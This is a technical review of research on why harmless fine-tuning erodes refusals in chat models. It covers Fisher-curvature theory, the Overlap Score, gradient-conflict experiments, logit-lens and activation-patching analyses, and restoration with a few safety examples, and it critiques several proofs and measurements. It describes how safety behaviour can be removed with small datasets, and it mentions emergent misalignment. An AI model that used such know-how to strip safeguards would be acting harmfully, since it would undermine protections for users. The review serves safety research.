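Ponkshe and colleagues predict that defences based on projection or filtering will lose about as much utility as they gain in safety. Two results contradict this. RefusalGuard reduced attack success rates by roughly 30 points and lowered accuracy by about two points. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) presents a method that freezes the parts of the weights most relevant to safety. After fine-tuning with this method on three tasks, Llama-2-7b-Chat had an average harmfulness score of 2.4%, the same as before, and it still improved at the tasks. If these results hold up, refusals and useful skills can share many directions and still be separable.

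Ponkshe's experiments measured mathematical ability after training on mathematics, and harmfulness after training that included harmful answers. The projection results therefore don't show whether removing a safety direction from the mathematics update would have preserved refusals, which is the question that matters most for benign fine-tuning. The candidate safety directions built from safe answers are also a weak test, because the models trained on those answers had barely learned to refuse. Llama 2 7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness on a five-point scale after this training, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version.

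Other evidence on whether safety has a fixed location is mixed. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, searched for safety regions made up of individual weights, neurons or LoRA weights. They located each region ten times, with different harmful prompts, and divided the number of components common to all ten versions by the number that appeared in any of them. For most methods and models, this ratio was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell sharply when they excluded components that also mattered for ordinary instructions, for example from 0.62 to 0.16 for neurons in Llama 2's chat model.

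Li and colleagues concluded that current methods don't reliably find a stable safety region. With ten versions, however, their measure can give a low score even when the versions share most of their components, because each version adds its own stray components to the total. If the versions are equally large and share nothing beyond a common core, the core makes up 94% of each version at a score of 0.62 and 66% at a score of 0.16. The low scores are therefore compatible with a substantial core of neurons that matter more for safety than for other tasks.

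A search could also miss a safety subspace because it uses the wrong variables. Because of superposition, raw activations mix safety features with others. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) proposes searching instead with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state with a small number of active features. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this method can recover the safety subspace with arbitrarily small error, while a direct search of the activations cannot.

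Finding the right directions may still not be enough to protect refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which freezing the weights most important for safety did not preserve it during fine-tuning. Training could have weakened refusals through the remaining weights, and directions measured before training can become outdated as the model changes.

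## Why an update that starts orthogonal may not stay so

In a theory published in February 2026, Max Springer and colleagues at Princeton University argued that harmless fine-tuning can start at right angles to all the directions refusal depends on and still turn towards them later, because the slope of the new task's loss changes as the weights move. (Jacob Springer, whose group compared versions of OLMo-1B, is a different researcher.)

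### A random update would do almost no harm

Springer and colleagues started with a null model, a simple baseline that real fine-tuning should match if nothing special is going on. Suppose refusals depend on $d$ perpendicular directions in the space of a model's $n$ weights, and fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction. Let $P$ keep only the part of a weight change that lies in those $d$ directions, the sensitive subspace. A random update favours no direction, so on average its squared length is spread evenly over all $n$ dimensions. The share in the sensitive subspace is

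$$\frac{\|P\,\Delta\theta\|^2}{\|\Delta\theta\|^2} \approx \frac{d}{n}$$

With 100 sensitive directions and 3 billion weights, a random update has, on average, about 3 in 100 million of its squared length inside the sensitive subspace. If damage grows with the square of the distance moved inside that subspace, a random update does about 30 million times less damage than an equally long one that lies entirely inside it, so refusals should survive.

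The true number of sensitive directions could be much larger than 100. Springer and colleagues proved that if a layer's outputs and error signals for safe answers lie in $r$ dimensions, the gradients for a square weight matrix with $D$ rows span at most $rD$ of its $D^2$ dimensions. With a single refusal direction in a layer of width 4,096, up to 4,096 of the matrix's 16.8 million dimensions could therefore be sensitive. That is at most one in 4,096, so random updates would still mostly miss them.

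Refusals often don't survive fine-tuning, so at least one assumption of the null model must be wrong. Springer and colleagues blamed the assumptions that updates are random and that the sensitive directions stay fixed during training. The first is false because each update depends on the hidden activity of the new examples. Harmless questions share much of that activity with harmful ones, which could make the overlap far larger than $d/n$ at the very first step. The failure of the null model is therefore not in itself evidence that the training path bends.

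They also cited an experiment in which changing a small, specific set of weights destroyed refusals, while changing a random set of the same size had almost no effect. They counted this as evidence against the null model, but the null model predicts that random changes will do little harm.

### Fisher information

The theory also has to specify how much damage a given change in the weights causes. Elastic weight consolidation, described in the previous section, gives each weight a single Fisher value, but the full Fisher information is a matrix that also covers combinations of weights.

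For a prompt $x$ and a possible answer $y$, the gradient of the answer's log-probability shows how a small change in each weight would make that answer more or less likely. The Fisher matrix averages the products of these gradients over prompts and over the model's own answers:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\; \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)^{\top}\big]$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$. For a direction $v$ of length one, $v^{\top} F v$ is the average squared rate at which log-probabilities change as the weights move along $v$. The eigenvectors of $F$ are perpendicular directions, and their eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ measure how sensitive the answers are to moving the weights along each one. The $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace.

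Take a model with one weight $w$ that refuses with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ and otherwise complies. As $w$ increases, the log-probability of refusing changes at the rate $1-p$ and that of complying at the rate $-p$. The Fisher information is the average of the squares:

$$p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p\,(1-p)$$

At $w = 2$, the model refuses 88% of the time and the Fisher information is 0.105.

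Springer and colleagues defined lost alignment as the fall in the average log-probability of the answers that the aligned model would give. They assumed that the aligned model already produces the ideal distribution of answers, so the loss starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. The first term that matters is then quadratic:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

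In the one-weight model, moving $w$ from 2 to 1.5 lowers the refusal rate to 82%. The formula gives a loss of 0.0131, and the exact value is 0.0149.

This is the curvature formula from the section on pretraining, with $F$ in place of the matrix $H_{\text{old}}$. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the same approximation to pretrained abilities. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested the Fisher version on Llama 3 8B over 30 tasks. Their predictions of lost alignment closely matched the measured losses ($R^2 = 0.991$, where 1 is a perfect match).

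Researchers often compute the Fisher information from fixed reference answers instead of the model's own. This version is called the empirical Fisher, and Springer's experiments used it. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns against treating it as identical to the curvature when the model is not at an optimum.

### Three conditions for instability

Springer and colleagues then set out their three-part Alignment Instability Condition, in which $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss before the first step.

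1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Refusals depend strongly on $d$ directions and hardly at all on the rest: $\lambda_d \ge \lambda$ and $\sum_{j>d}\lambda_j \le \varepsilon$.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient starts almost at right angles to those directions: $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As training follows the gradient, the gradient turns towards those directions: $\|F^{1/2} P H g\| \ge \gamma$.

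$H$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, the matrix that describes how the loss gradient changes when the weights move. The product $Hg$ is the change in the gradient per unit of movement along $g$, and $F^{1/2}$ makes changes in the more sensitive directions count more.

In this theory, therefore, the curvature of the new loss, measured by $H$, determines whether training moves in a given direction, and the curvature of the old loss, measured by $F$, determines how much damage that movement does.

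### How the bend leads to a fourth power

Imagine gradient descent with steps so small that the weights follow a smooth path $\theta(t)$ from the starting point $\theta^*$. Training time $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. The weights move against the gradient, so their velocity is $\dot\theta = -g(\theta)$.
2. As they move, the gradient changes. Differentiating the velocity gives the acceleration, $\ddot\theta = -H\dot\theta = Hg$.
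3. Near the start, the path is therefore
$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3)$$
4. Projecting onto the sensitive subspace nearly removes the first term, because of initial orthogonality. What remains is about $\tfrac{t^2}{2}PHg$, which after weighting by $F^{1/2}$ has a length of at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2$.
5. Putting that drift into the quadratic formula gives a loss of at least
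$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2\Big)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\gamma^2 t^4$$

An example with two weights shows how an update that starts orthogonal to an old behaviour can later change it. Let the old behaviour depend only on weight $a$, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$, and let the new task's loss be $-b + ab$. Both weights start at zero, where the new task's gradient is $(0, -1)$, so training at first raises $b$ and does not change $a$. Once $b$ is positive, the gradient is $(b,\,-1+a)$, so lowering $a$ also reduces the new task's loss. After a short training time $t$, $a$ has drifted to about $-t^2/2$.

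At $t = 0.1$, $a$ has moved to −0.005 and the old loss is 0.0000125. At $t = 0.2$, $a$ is −0.02 and the loss is 0.0002, 16 times as much. Something like this can happen whenever the best value of one weight depends on another. That is normal in a network with several layers, because the output depends on products of weights from different layers.

If the gradients overlap from the start, the drift initially grows in proportion to $t$ and the loss in proportion to $t^2$. When the bend is also present, the initial overlap contributes more to the drift until $t = 2\varepsilon/\gamma$, leaving aside the Fisher weighting. With an overlap of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a coupling of $\gamma = 1$, that is $t = 0.02$. The loss can therefore grow in proportion to $t^4$ only after the bend's contribution exceeds that of the initial overlap and before higher-order terms matter.

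Springer and colleagues offered fourth-power growth as an explanation for how quickly refusals collapse. But for small $t$, $t^4$ grows more slowly than $t^2$. It stays nearly flat and then rises steeply, which fits reports of models that seem stable for several steps before failing. Springer and colleagues also cited a sharp decline within the first five gradient steps. An overlap present from the start is a simpler explanation for that decline, unless those steps were very large.

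### Problems with the theorem

The theorem covers only a short stretch at the start of training. It assumes the coupling and does not show that Llama or Qwen has it when trained on Alpaca. It also gives a lower bound, so the actual damage could be larger and grow at a different rate.

The proof has a gap as well. The quadratic formula for lost behaviour has an error of the order of the cube of the distance moved. The weights move a distance roughly proportional to $t$, so this error is of order $t^3$, and for small $t$ that is larger than $t^4$. The stated lower bound can therefore be negative in the very region where the theorem is supposed to apply. (A smaller slip is that the main text multiplies $\gamma^2 t^4$ by $\lambda$, although $\gamma$ already includes the sensitivity. The proof in the appendix leaves $\lambda$ out.)

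The fourth power can probably still be justified in the simplest case, where moving along $g$ has no first-order effect on the aligned answers. Their probabilities then change in proportion to $t^2$, and the loss depends on the square of those changes, which gives $t^4$. But the $t^2$ change comes from both the bend in the path and the curvature of the model's outputs along the straight part of the path. The third condition does not account for this curvature, which could cancel the effect of the bend or add to it, so coupling makes a quartic loss plausible but does not guarantee it.

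The theorem describes training without any projection, so it doesn't establish Springer and colleagues' further conclusion that projection defences fail unless they keep updating the directions they protect. In the two-weight example, removing the $a$ part of every step keeps $a$ at zero however much the gradient turns. A fixed projection applied at every step can still fail if the sensitive directions change, but in the proof that change is a correction that weakens the bound. The theorem better supports a warning against checking for orthogonality only at the start and then training without constraint.

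The February version presented the loss of alignment as inevitable under the three conditions, but a June abstract more modestly describes sufficient conditions under which fixed, first-order protection "can fail". The June abstract is listed under Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), including Springer, with the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. That title is about adversarial attacks, and the listing seems to have attached it to the wrong abstract.

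Nobody can say how often real fine-tuning meets the third condition without measuring the coupling, which Springer and colleagues called prohibitively expensive to compute. They nevertheless recommended that developers estimate it before training. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* agrees that the full Hessian is out of reach for a large language model, since it has one entry for every pair of weights. But the condition requires only the product $Hg$, which two gradient calculations can approximate:

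$$Hg \approx \frac{g(\theta^* + \delta g) - g(\theta^*)}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is a small number. In the two-weight example with $\delta = 0.01$, the gradient changes from $(0, -1)$ to $(-0.01, -1)$, so the estimate is $(-1, 0)$, which is exactly right. For a real model, researchers could compare this vector with the gradients of a hundred or so safe answers. They would need to take some care with numerical precision, but the amount of computation seems manageable.

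### Seven datasets and the Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory on two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They first checked whether safety depends on a few directions. For each weight matrix, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails and used a random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrices fell off sharply in every layer, as the first condition requires.

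Part of this result follows from the method, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The steep decline within those 100 is more informative, but it would be easier to interpret alongside the same measurement for an ordinary skill. It is also doubtful that the sensitive directions are as sharply curved as Springer and colleagues describe, since *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that alignment makes the safety curvature much flatter.

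They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Three were ordinary: SAMSum, 100 random Alpaca examples and 100 random GSM8K problems. The fourth was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected as especially damaging to Llama 2's refusals. Two more contained bad medical or financial advice, and the last was openly harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for the four datasets with harmless content.

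| Training data | Qwen3, LoRA | Qwen3, full | Llama 3.2, LoRA | Llama 3.2, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| GSM8K, random | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |

With one narrow exception, the other three datasets left the models more harmful than any of these did.

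Llama's harmfulness score did not rise after LoRA training on SAMSum or GSM8K. In both cases it was 1.10, which is 0.01 below its starting point, a negligible change. These results don't fit Springer and colleagues' statement that every dataset increased harmfulness, which would support their view that some damage is unavoidable. Qwen lost far more of its refusals after training on GSM8K, so the dataset alone doesn't determine the result.

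To predict the damage, they computed an Overlap Score from the weight change $\Delta w$ in each matrix:

$$\text{Overlap Score} = (R\,\Delta w)^{\top}\,\hat F\,(R\,\Delta w)$$

$R$ is the random projection and $\hat F$ is the Fisher matrix estimated from the 100 safe answers. The score equals the quadratic formula for lost behaviour, apart from a factor of one half. Because $\hat F$ is an average over 100 gradients, it is also the average squared inner product between the compressed update and the compressed gradient of each safe answer.

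Under full fine-tuning, the bad-advice datasets had scores similar to the openly harmful one, and the ordinary datasets scored much lower. But the score didn't clearly separate the selected Alpaca subset from the ordinary data, even though that subset raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, against 1.76 for random Alpaca examples. This was the most important case for benign fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues suggested that noise from the random projection or the variety of Alpaca's examples might explain the poor separation.

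Full fine-tuning on GSM8K raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.68 of the selected subset. The description of the ordinary datasets implies that GSM8K had a low Overlap Score. If so, the score corresponded more closely to the datasets' labels than to the change in Qwen's harmfulness.

The score also mixes an update's direction with its length. Doubling the length quadruples the score. Compressing to 4,096 numbers makes this worse, because the noise in each inner product is squared and so doesn't average out. This noise adds a floor of about 1/4,096 of the product of the squared lengths of the update and the gradient, even when the two were orthogonal before compression. Some datasets could therefore score higher just because they moved the weights further. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that updates of comparable length can have very different effects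 on general abilities, so length alone is not a reliable guide. Dividing the score by the squared length of the update would have separated direction from length.

Under LoRA, the score showed no such clear relationship with harmfulness. One of Springer's explanations is that LoRA introduces "intruder dimensions", new dominant directions in the weight matrices that make the original Fisher matrix less reliable. The other is that LoRA strengthens the curvature coupling, which the score doesn't measure. The second explanation seems weak, because the score's quadratic formula depends only on the final weight change, which already includes any bend in the path. If the score fails for LoRA, either the change was too large for the approximation or the Fisher estimate was poor.

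The successes support the idea that movement in sensitive directions damages refusals, but for the same reason, we can't tell from them whether the update started out orthogonal and turned toward those directions or pointed in them from the first step.

Researchers usually use the bad-advice datasets to study emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning produces a new, broadly bad persona. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* describes the original example, in which GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then gave misaligned answers to general questions. Losing refusals is a different change, in which the model merely stops declining harmful requests. A rating based only on harmful requests can't distinguish the two, so the score's success on those datasets is weaker evidence about lost refusals than it looks.

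### Has anyone measured the growth over time?

Springer's harmfulness table compares models only before and after fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the change is quartic, quadratic or linear. Work by other groups comes closer to testing the quartic law, but none of it does so directly.

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) tracked the drift in a model's activations during harmless fine-tuning. It defined a "reversion direction" that points back towards the model's behaviour from an earlier, larger phase of training. The cosine between the drift and this direction was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along the direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task.

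A cosine of 0.43 after one update is hard to reconcile with initial orthogonality, and the blocking experiment suggests that the direction matters for refusals. The later rise to 0.65 could come from the training path bending, so initial overlap and bending may both contribute. But these directions are in activation space and need not correspond to the most sensitive directions in the weights.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* measured the effect of curvature in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on narrow data, then trained it on pretraining data and tracked how it lost the fine-tuned behaviour. They split the damage to that behaviour at each step into a first-order part, which depends on gradient conflict, and a second-order part, which depends on curvature. The second-order part mattered more when the fine-tuning had included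 a higher proportion of narrow data. Curvature could erase the behaviour even when the gradients didn't conflict.

This supports the quadratic formula for damage and is consistent with the blind spot described in the first section. It is not evidence for the fourth power, because the second-order part here is the curvature of the old loss along the update, which would do damage even if the path were straight.

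Batra and colleagues derived a quadratic law for how alignment erodes over successive rounds of adaptation. Their formula gives this law if each round moves the weights by the same amount in the same direction, since after $k$ rounds the weights have moved $k$ times as far and the loss is $k^2$ times as large. This law doesn't contradict Springer's result, which concerns the path within a single round and assumes that the initial overlap is negligible.

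### An explanation that doesn't need a bend

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, gave a rival account in which initial overlap is enough to change a model's outputs on other inputs. They studied fine-tuning on a few examples, where the weights move so little that the outputs change almost linearly with them. Gradient descent then moves the weights almost entirely within the space spanned by the gradients of the model's outputs on the new examples. If every direction in that space also affects the outputs on some other group of inputs, learning the new examples must change those outputs too.

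Their lower bound on this "spillover" has a simple form. Let $r_0$ be the list of initial errors on the new examples, and $\sigma_{\max}$ the largest rate at which their outputs can change as the weights move. To remove the errors, the weights must move a distance of at least about $\|r_0\|/\sigma_{\max}$. Let $\gamma_{\text{ov}}$ be the smallest typical change in the other outputs per unit of movement within the space. Then

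$$\text{spillover} \ge c\left(\frac{\gamma_{\text{ov}}\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where $c$ is a constant. Like the output formula in the first section, the bound multiplies an overlap by an initial error and has no blind spot for well-learned material. Any bend in the path appears in the proof only as a small correction.

The experiments used linear models, two-layer networks and a model with one attention layer, all on synthetic data, with results averaged over 40 trials. Spillover closely tracked the overlap between the subspaces containing the two groups of inputs. A penalty on moving the weights from their starting values made them move less, but large overlap still produced large spillover.

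Awasthi and colleagues also concluded that distance between inputs fails to predict spillover, because spillover grew as the distance increased. They increased the distance by spreading the second group more widely around the same average, which also made its inputs larger. In a linear model, the same weight change has a larger effect on larger inputs. The result is therefore evidence against plain distance as a predictor, but not against the cosine similarity that Hsiung and colleagues used in Llama 2, because cosine similarity ignores vector length.

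This theory is also hard to apply to language models. Its bound depends on the least-overlapping direction in the whole space, so it weakens as the number of examples grows, and Alpaca has 52,000. Spillover, as the theory defines it, includes any change in the outputs, even harmless rewording. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that their account still needs a detailed test on real language models.

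For now, overlap from the start seems the better explanation of early damage, mainly because the cosine is large after one update and the decline is reportedly rapid. The bend Springer describes could still matter when the initial overlap is tiny, or for defences that remove the overlap only once.

To test this directly, researchers could save a model after each of its first few dozen updates on Alpaca and measure how far its answer probabilities on a fixed set of harmful prompts had moved from those of the original model. On a graph with logarithmic axes, growth with the square of training time would appear as a line with a slope of 2, and growth with the fourth power would have a slope of 4. Attack success rates would be too coarse for this, because a refusal can become much less likely before the model first complies.

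The horizontal axis should show the accumulated learning rate $t$, not the number of steps. Many training runs raise the learning rate steadily from zero, and during that phase $t$ grows with the square of the number of steps. Damage that is quadratic in $t$ would then grow as the fourth power of the number of steps, even if the path did not bend.

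## Refusals overridden, not erased, after 100 harmless examples

Benign fine-tuning can undo most of a model's refusals in about 25 weight updates. Yitong Guo, Xiaoyi Chen and colleagues showed this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They then compared the models' internal activity before and after to find out whether fine-tuning had destroyed what the models learned in safety training or only kept it from affecting their output.

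Guo and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each in three versions: as released, after supervised training on 256 extra safety examples, and after supervised training on about 10,000. For the larger set, GPT-4o wrote refusals to harmful prompts from a public dataset. Both kinds of extra training reduced the attack success rate on HEx-PHI to zero. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples for five epochs, in batches of 20. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge.

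| Model | Attack success before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | MMLU before | MMLU after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 extra | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 extra | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 256 extra | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
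| Qwen2.5, 10,000 extra | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

A little extra safety training seems to have made models more harmful after fine-tuning. In all four comparisons, the version trained on 256 extra safety examples had a perfect safety score before fine-tuning but ended up more harmful than the released model. How a model learned to refuse made little difference. The harmfulness rate of a Llama model trained with direct preference optimization rose from 0% to 67% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and to only 68% after 5,000.

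Other abilities suffered less. Accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen, an average relative loss of about 10%. The contrast is weaker for Llama because all three versions also lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. It is clearest in a LoRA run on 5,000 Alpaca examples, which raised attack success from 0% to 58.8% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, while MMLU fell by only two points.

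Science questions are also an unequal comparison with refusals. Guo and colleagues first trained these models on science questions to match the safety training, but both models already scored above 92% before that, so the test measured knowledge from pretraining, whereas the models learned to refuse later. A test on news articles is fairer, at least for Qwen, whose score rose from 32.1 to 39.4 with training and fell only to 37.9 after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Qwen therefore kept most of a recently learned skill after the same fine-tuning that removed most of its refusals. This is some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning wears away whatever a model learned last.

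### Does the damage need conflicting gradients?

Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of refusals on a minority of harmless examples whose gradients work against safety. If such examples were the whole problem, fine-tuning on data without them should leave refusals intact. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by two existing measures of gradient conflict and fine-tuned Llama on the 100 with the least conflict. The table shows attack success rates.

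| Llama 3.1 version | Random examples | Least conflict, first measure | Least conflict, second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues loosely describe the damage from high-conflict, low-conflict and random subsets as comparable. They give no scores for the high-conflict subsets, and the low-conflict ones did less damage than random examples in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 points. The random column is within four points of the Alpaca results in the first table, so the larger gaps are probably not noise. Elsewhere they say more carefully that conflict affects how severe the loss is but isn't necessary for it.

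Even after fine-tuning on the mildest subset, the model gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful prompts, so refusals can fail even when no example conflicts strongly with them.

Low average conflict between gradients is compatible with heavy overlap in the weights that two tasks use. For example, the gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have an inner product of zero although both tasks use both weights. Averages over prompts can mislead too. Suppose a model prefers refusing to complying by a margin of 2 on each of two harmful prompts, and an update moves one margin to 5 and the other to −1. The average is still 2, but the model now answers one of the prompts. Anyone selecting data must also rank it before training, so the ranking can't reflect how the gradients change over the next 25 updates.

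### Safety training made the curvature look flatter

Guo and colleagues propose that a pretrained model already represents harmful content, and that safety training mainly routes those representations to a refusal at the output. On this account, benign fine-tuning disrupts the last part of that route but leaves the model's recognition of harm in place.

Their first evidence is the Fisher information, which they estimated separately for each weight matrix using 100 safety prompts with refusals and 100 science questions with correct answers. In the starting model, the strongest direction accounted for 0.491 of the sensitivity across the 64 strongest directions for safety, and 0.271 for science. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 0.718 and 0.223.

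Refusals may depend on few directions partly because they are so alike. If 100 refusals all called for the same weight change, one direction would account for all of them, however the network worked. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in four chat models in *Safety at One Shot*. The main directions of the gradient from a single general refusal overlapped with those of the average gradient from 256 refusals by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap.

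Guo and colleagues then tracked the largest eigenvalue in each layer, which they call sharpness. Extra safety training reduced it about a hundredfold across most of the network. After 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer. The increase was in the matrix that writes the layer's feedforward output back into the hidden state. For science questions, the same matrix's sharpness rose only 1.2-fold.

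The flattening conflicts with the curvature theory in the previous section. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) placed alignment in sharply curved directions.

Some of this disagreement may come from the measurement. Guo and colleagues used the empirical Fisher, the version based on fixed reference answers. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, showed that this version need not capture curvature at all, even in simple linear regression. The one-weight model from the previous section, which refuses with probability $p$, shows how far apart the two can be. If the reference answer is always a refusal, they are

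$$\text{empirical Fisher} = (1-p)^2 \qquad \text{true Fisher} = p\,(1-p)$$

When safety training raises $p$ from 50% to 95%, the empirical Fisher falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, a hundredfold drop. The true Fisher falls only about fivefold, to 0.0475. Much of the measured flattening could therefore just mean that the model had learned its refusals well.

The later sharpening has the same problem. If $p$ falls back from 95% to 83%, the empirical Fisher rises nearly twelvefold and the true Fisher about threefold. The location of the increase is more informative than its size. Less confident refusals would normally enlarge the gradients in many layers, but here they shrank in the middle layers.

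Real flatness wouldn't protect refusals for long, either. If the weight in the one-weight model starts at 4, the model refuses 98% of the time and the curvature is very low. Moving the weight to −1 cuts the refusal rate to 27%. The quadratic formula predicts a loss of 0.22, but the actual loss is 1.21, because the formula uses only the curvature at the start and the loss steepens farther away.

### Reading the next word at every layer

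The second piece of evidence is more direct. The logit lens, a common interpretability tool, computes next-token scores from the hidden state at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Guo and colleagues used it at the point where the model is about to begin its answer to a harmful prompt. At each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the best score among a set of compliance tokens from the best score among a set of refusal tokens:

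$$m_\ell = \max_{\text{refusal tokens}} z_\ell \;-\; \max_{\text{compliance tokens}} z_\ell$$

A positive margin favours refusal. In the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples, the refusal score grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance score near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive. The refusal was overridden in the sense that whatever moves the model towards refusing still operates, but something else now has a stronger effect.

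*Overridden* fairly describes those curves, but they don't show that the model still recognizes harm, because refusal tokens might gain some score on any prompt. Running the same readout on harmless requests would show how much of the surviving signal is a response to harm.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested whether models recognize harmful instructions even when they don't refuse them. Hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. Hidden states a few tokens later, at the end of the full prompt, clustered by whether the model would refuse. To check that the two signals had different effects, the researchers gave the model harmless instructions and asked whether each could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction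 changed the model's reply from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not.

They also found that the harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged in models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. Such training is much harsher than fine-tuning on Alpaca, so recognition of harm could well survive benign fine-tuning too. But in the guard model Granite Guardian, training on Alpaca erased the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

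*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports similar results for the late layers, again after training on harmful data. In five models, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The late layers predicted refusal tokens in the original model and agreement or code in the fine-tuned model.

### Moving a hidden state from one model to the other

The logit lens only observes. To test what causes the change, Guo and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the fine-tuned model on a harmful prompt, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the state from the original model on the same prompt, and let the remaining layers continue. The effect of a patch is the share of the lost margin that it restores:

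$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

If the original margin is 3, the fine-tuned margin is −2 and the patched margin is 1, the effect is 0.6.

Patching from the original model into the fine-tuned one had a larger effect at deeper layers, and a patch at the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin. The reverse patch, from the fine-tuned model into the original, made the original's margin negative. Guo and colleagues concluded that the final layer is the main cause of the switch from refusing to complying.

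That conclusion is too strong. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a patch at one layer also carries the results of every layer before it. After the last layer, only a rescaling step and the output weights remain. If fine-tuning had changed neither, the effect of patching there would have been exactly 100%, wherever in the network the damage was. The 96.9% therefore mainly shows that the output weights changed little.

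The weaker effect at earlier layers is better evidence for the routing account. If patching a hidden state from the original model into a middle layer doesn't bring the refusal back, the later layers may be turning it into compliance. Early damage to how the model represents the prompt could produce the same pattern, though, because the patch covers only the position where the answer begins. Later layers also draw on the hidden states of the prompt's other tokens, which still come from the fine-tuned model. Restoring the original weights in only the last few layers would test the routing account more directly.

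### Ten safety examples, or one

If fine-tuning has only overridden refusals, they should be easy to restore, and Guo and colleagues report that they are. Training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

Zhang and colleagues restored refusals with a single example. They fine-tuned three models on ordinary tasks, then trained them for ten epochs on one refusal of a question about getting around security checks. The table shows attack success rates for SAMSum, the harmless dataset that weakened refusals most.

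| Model | Before | After SAMSum | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

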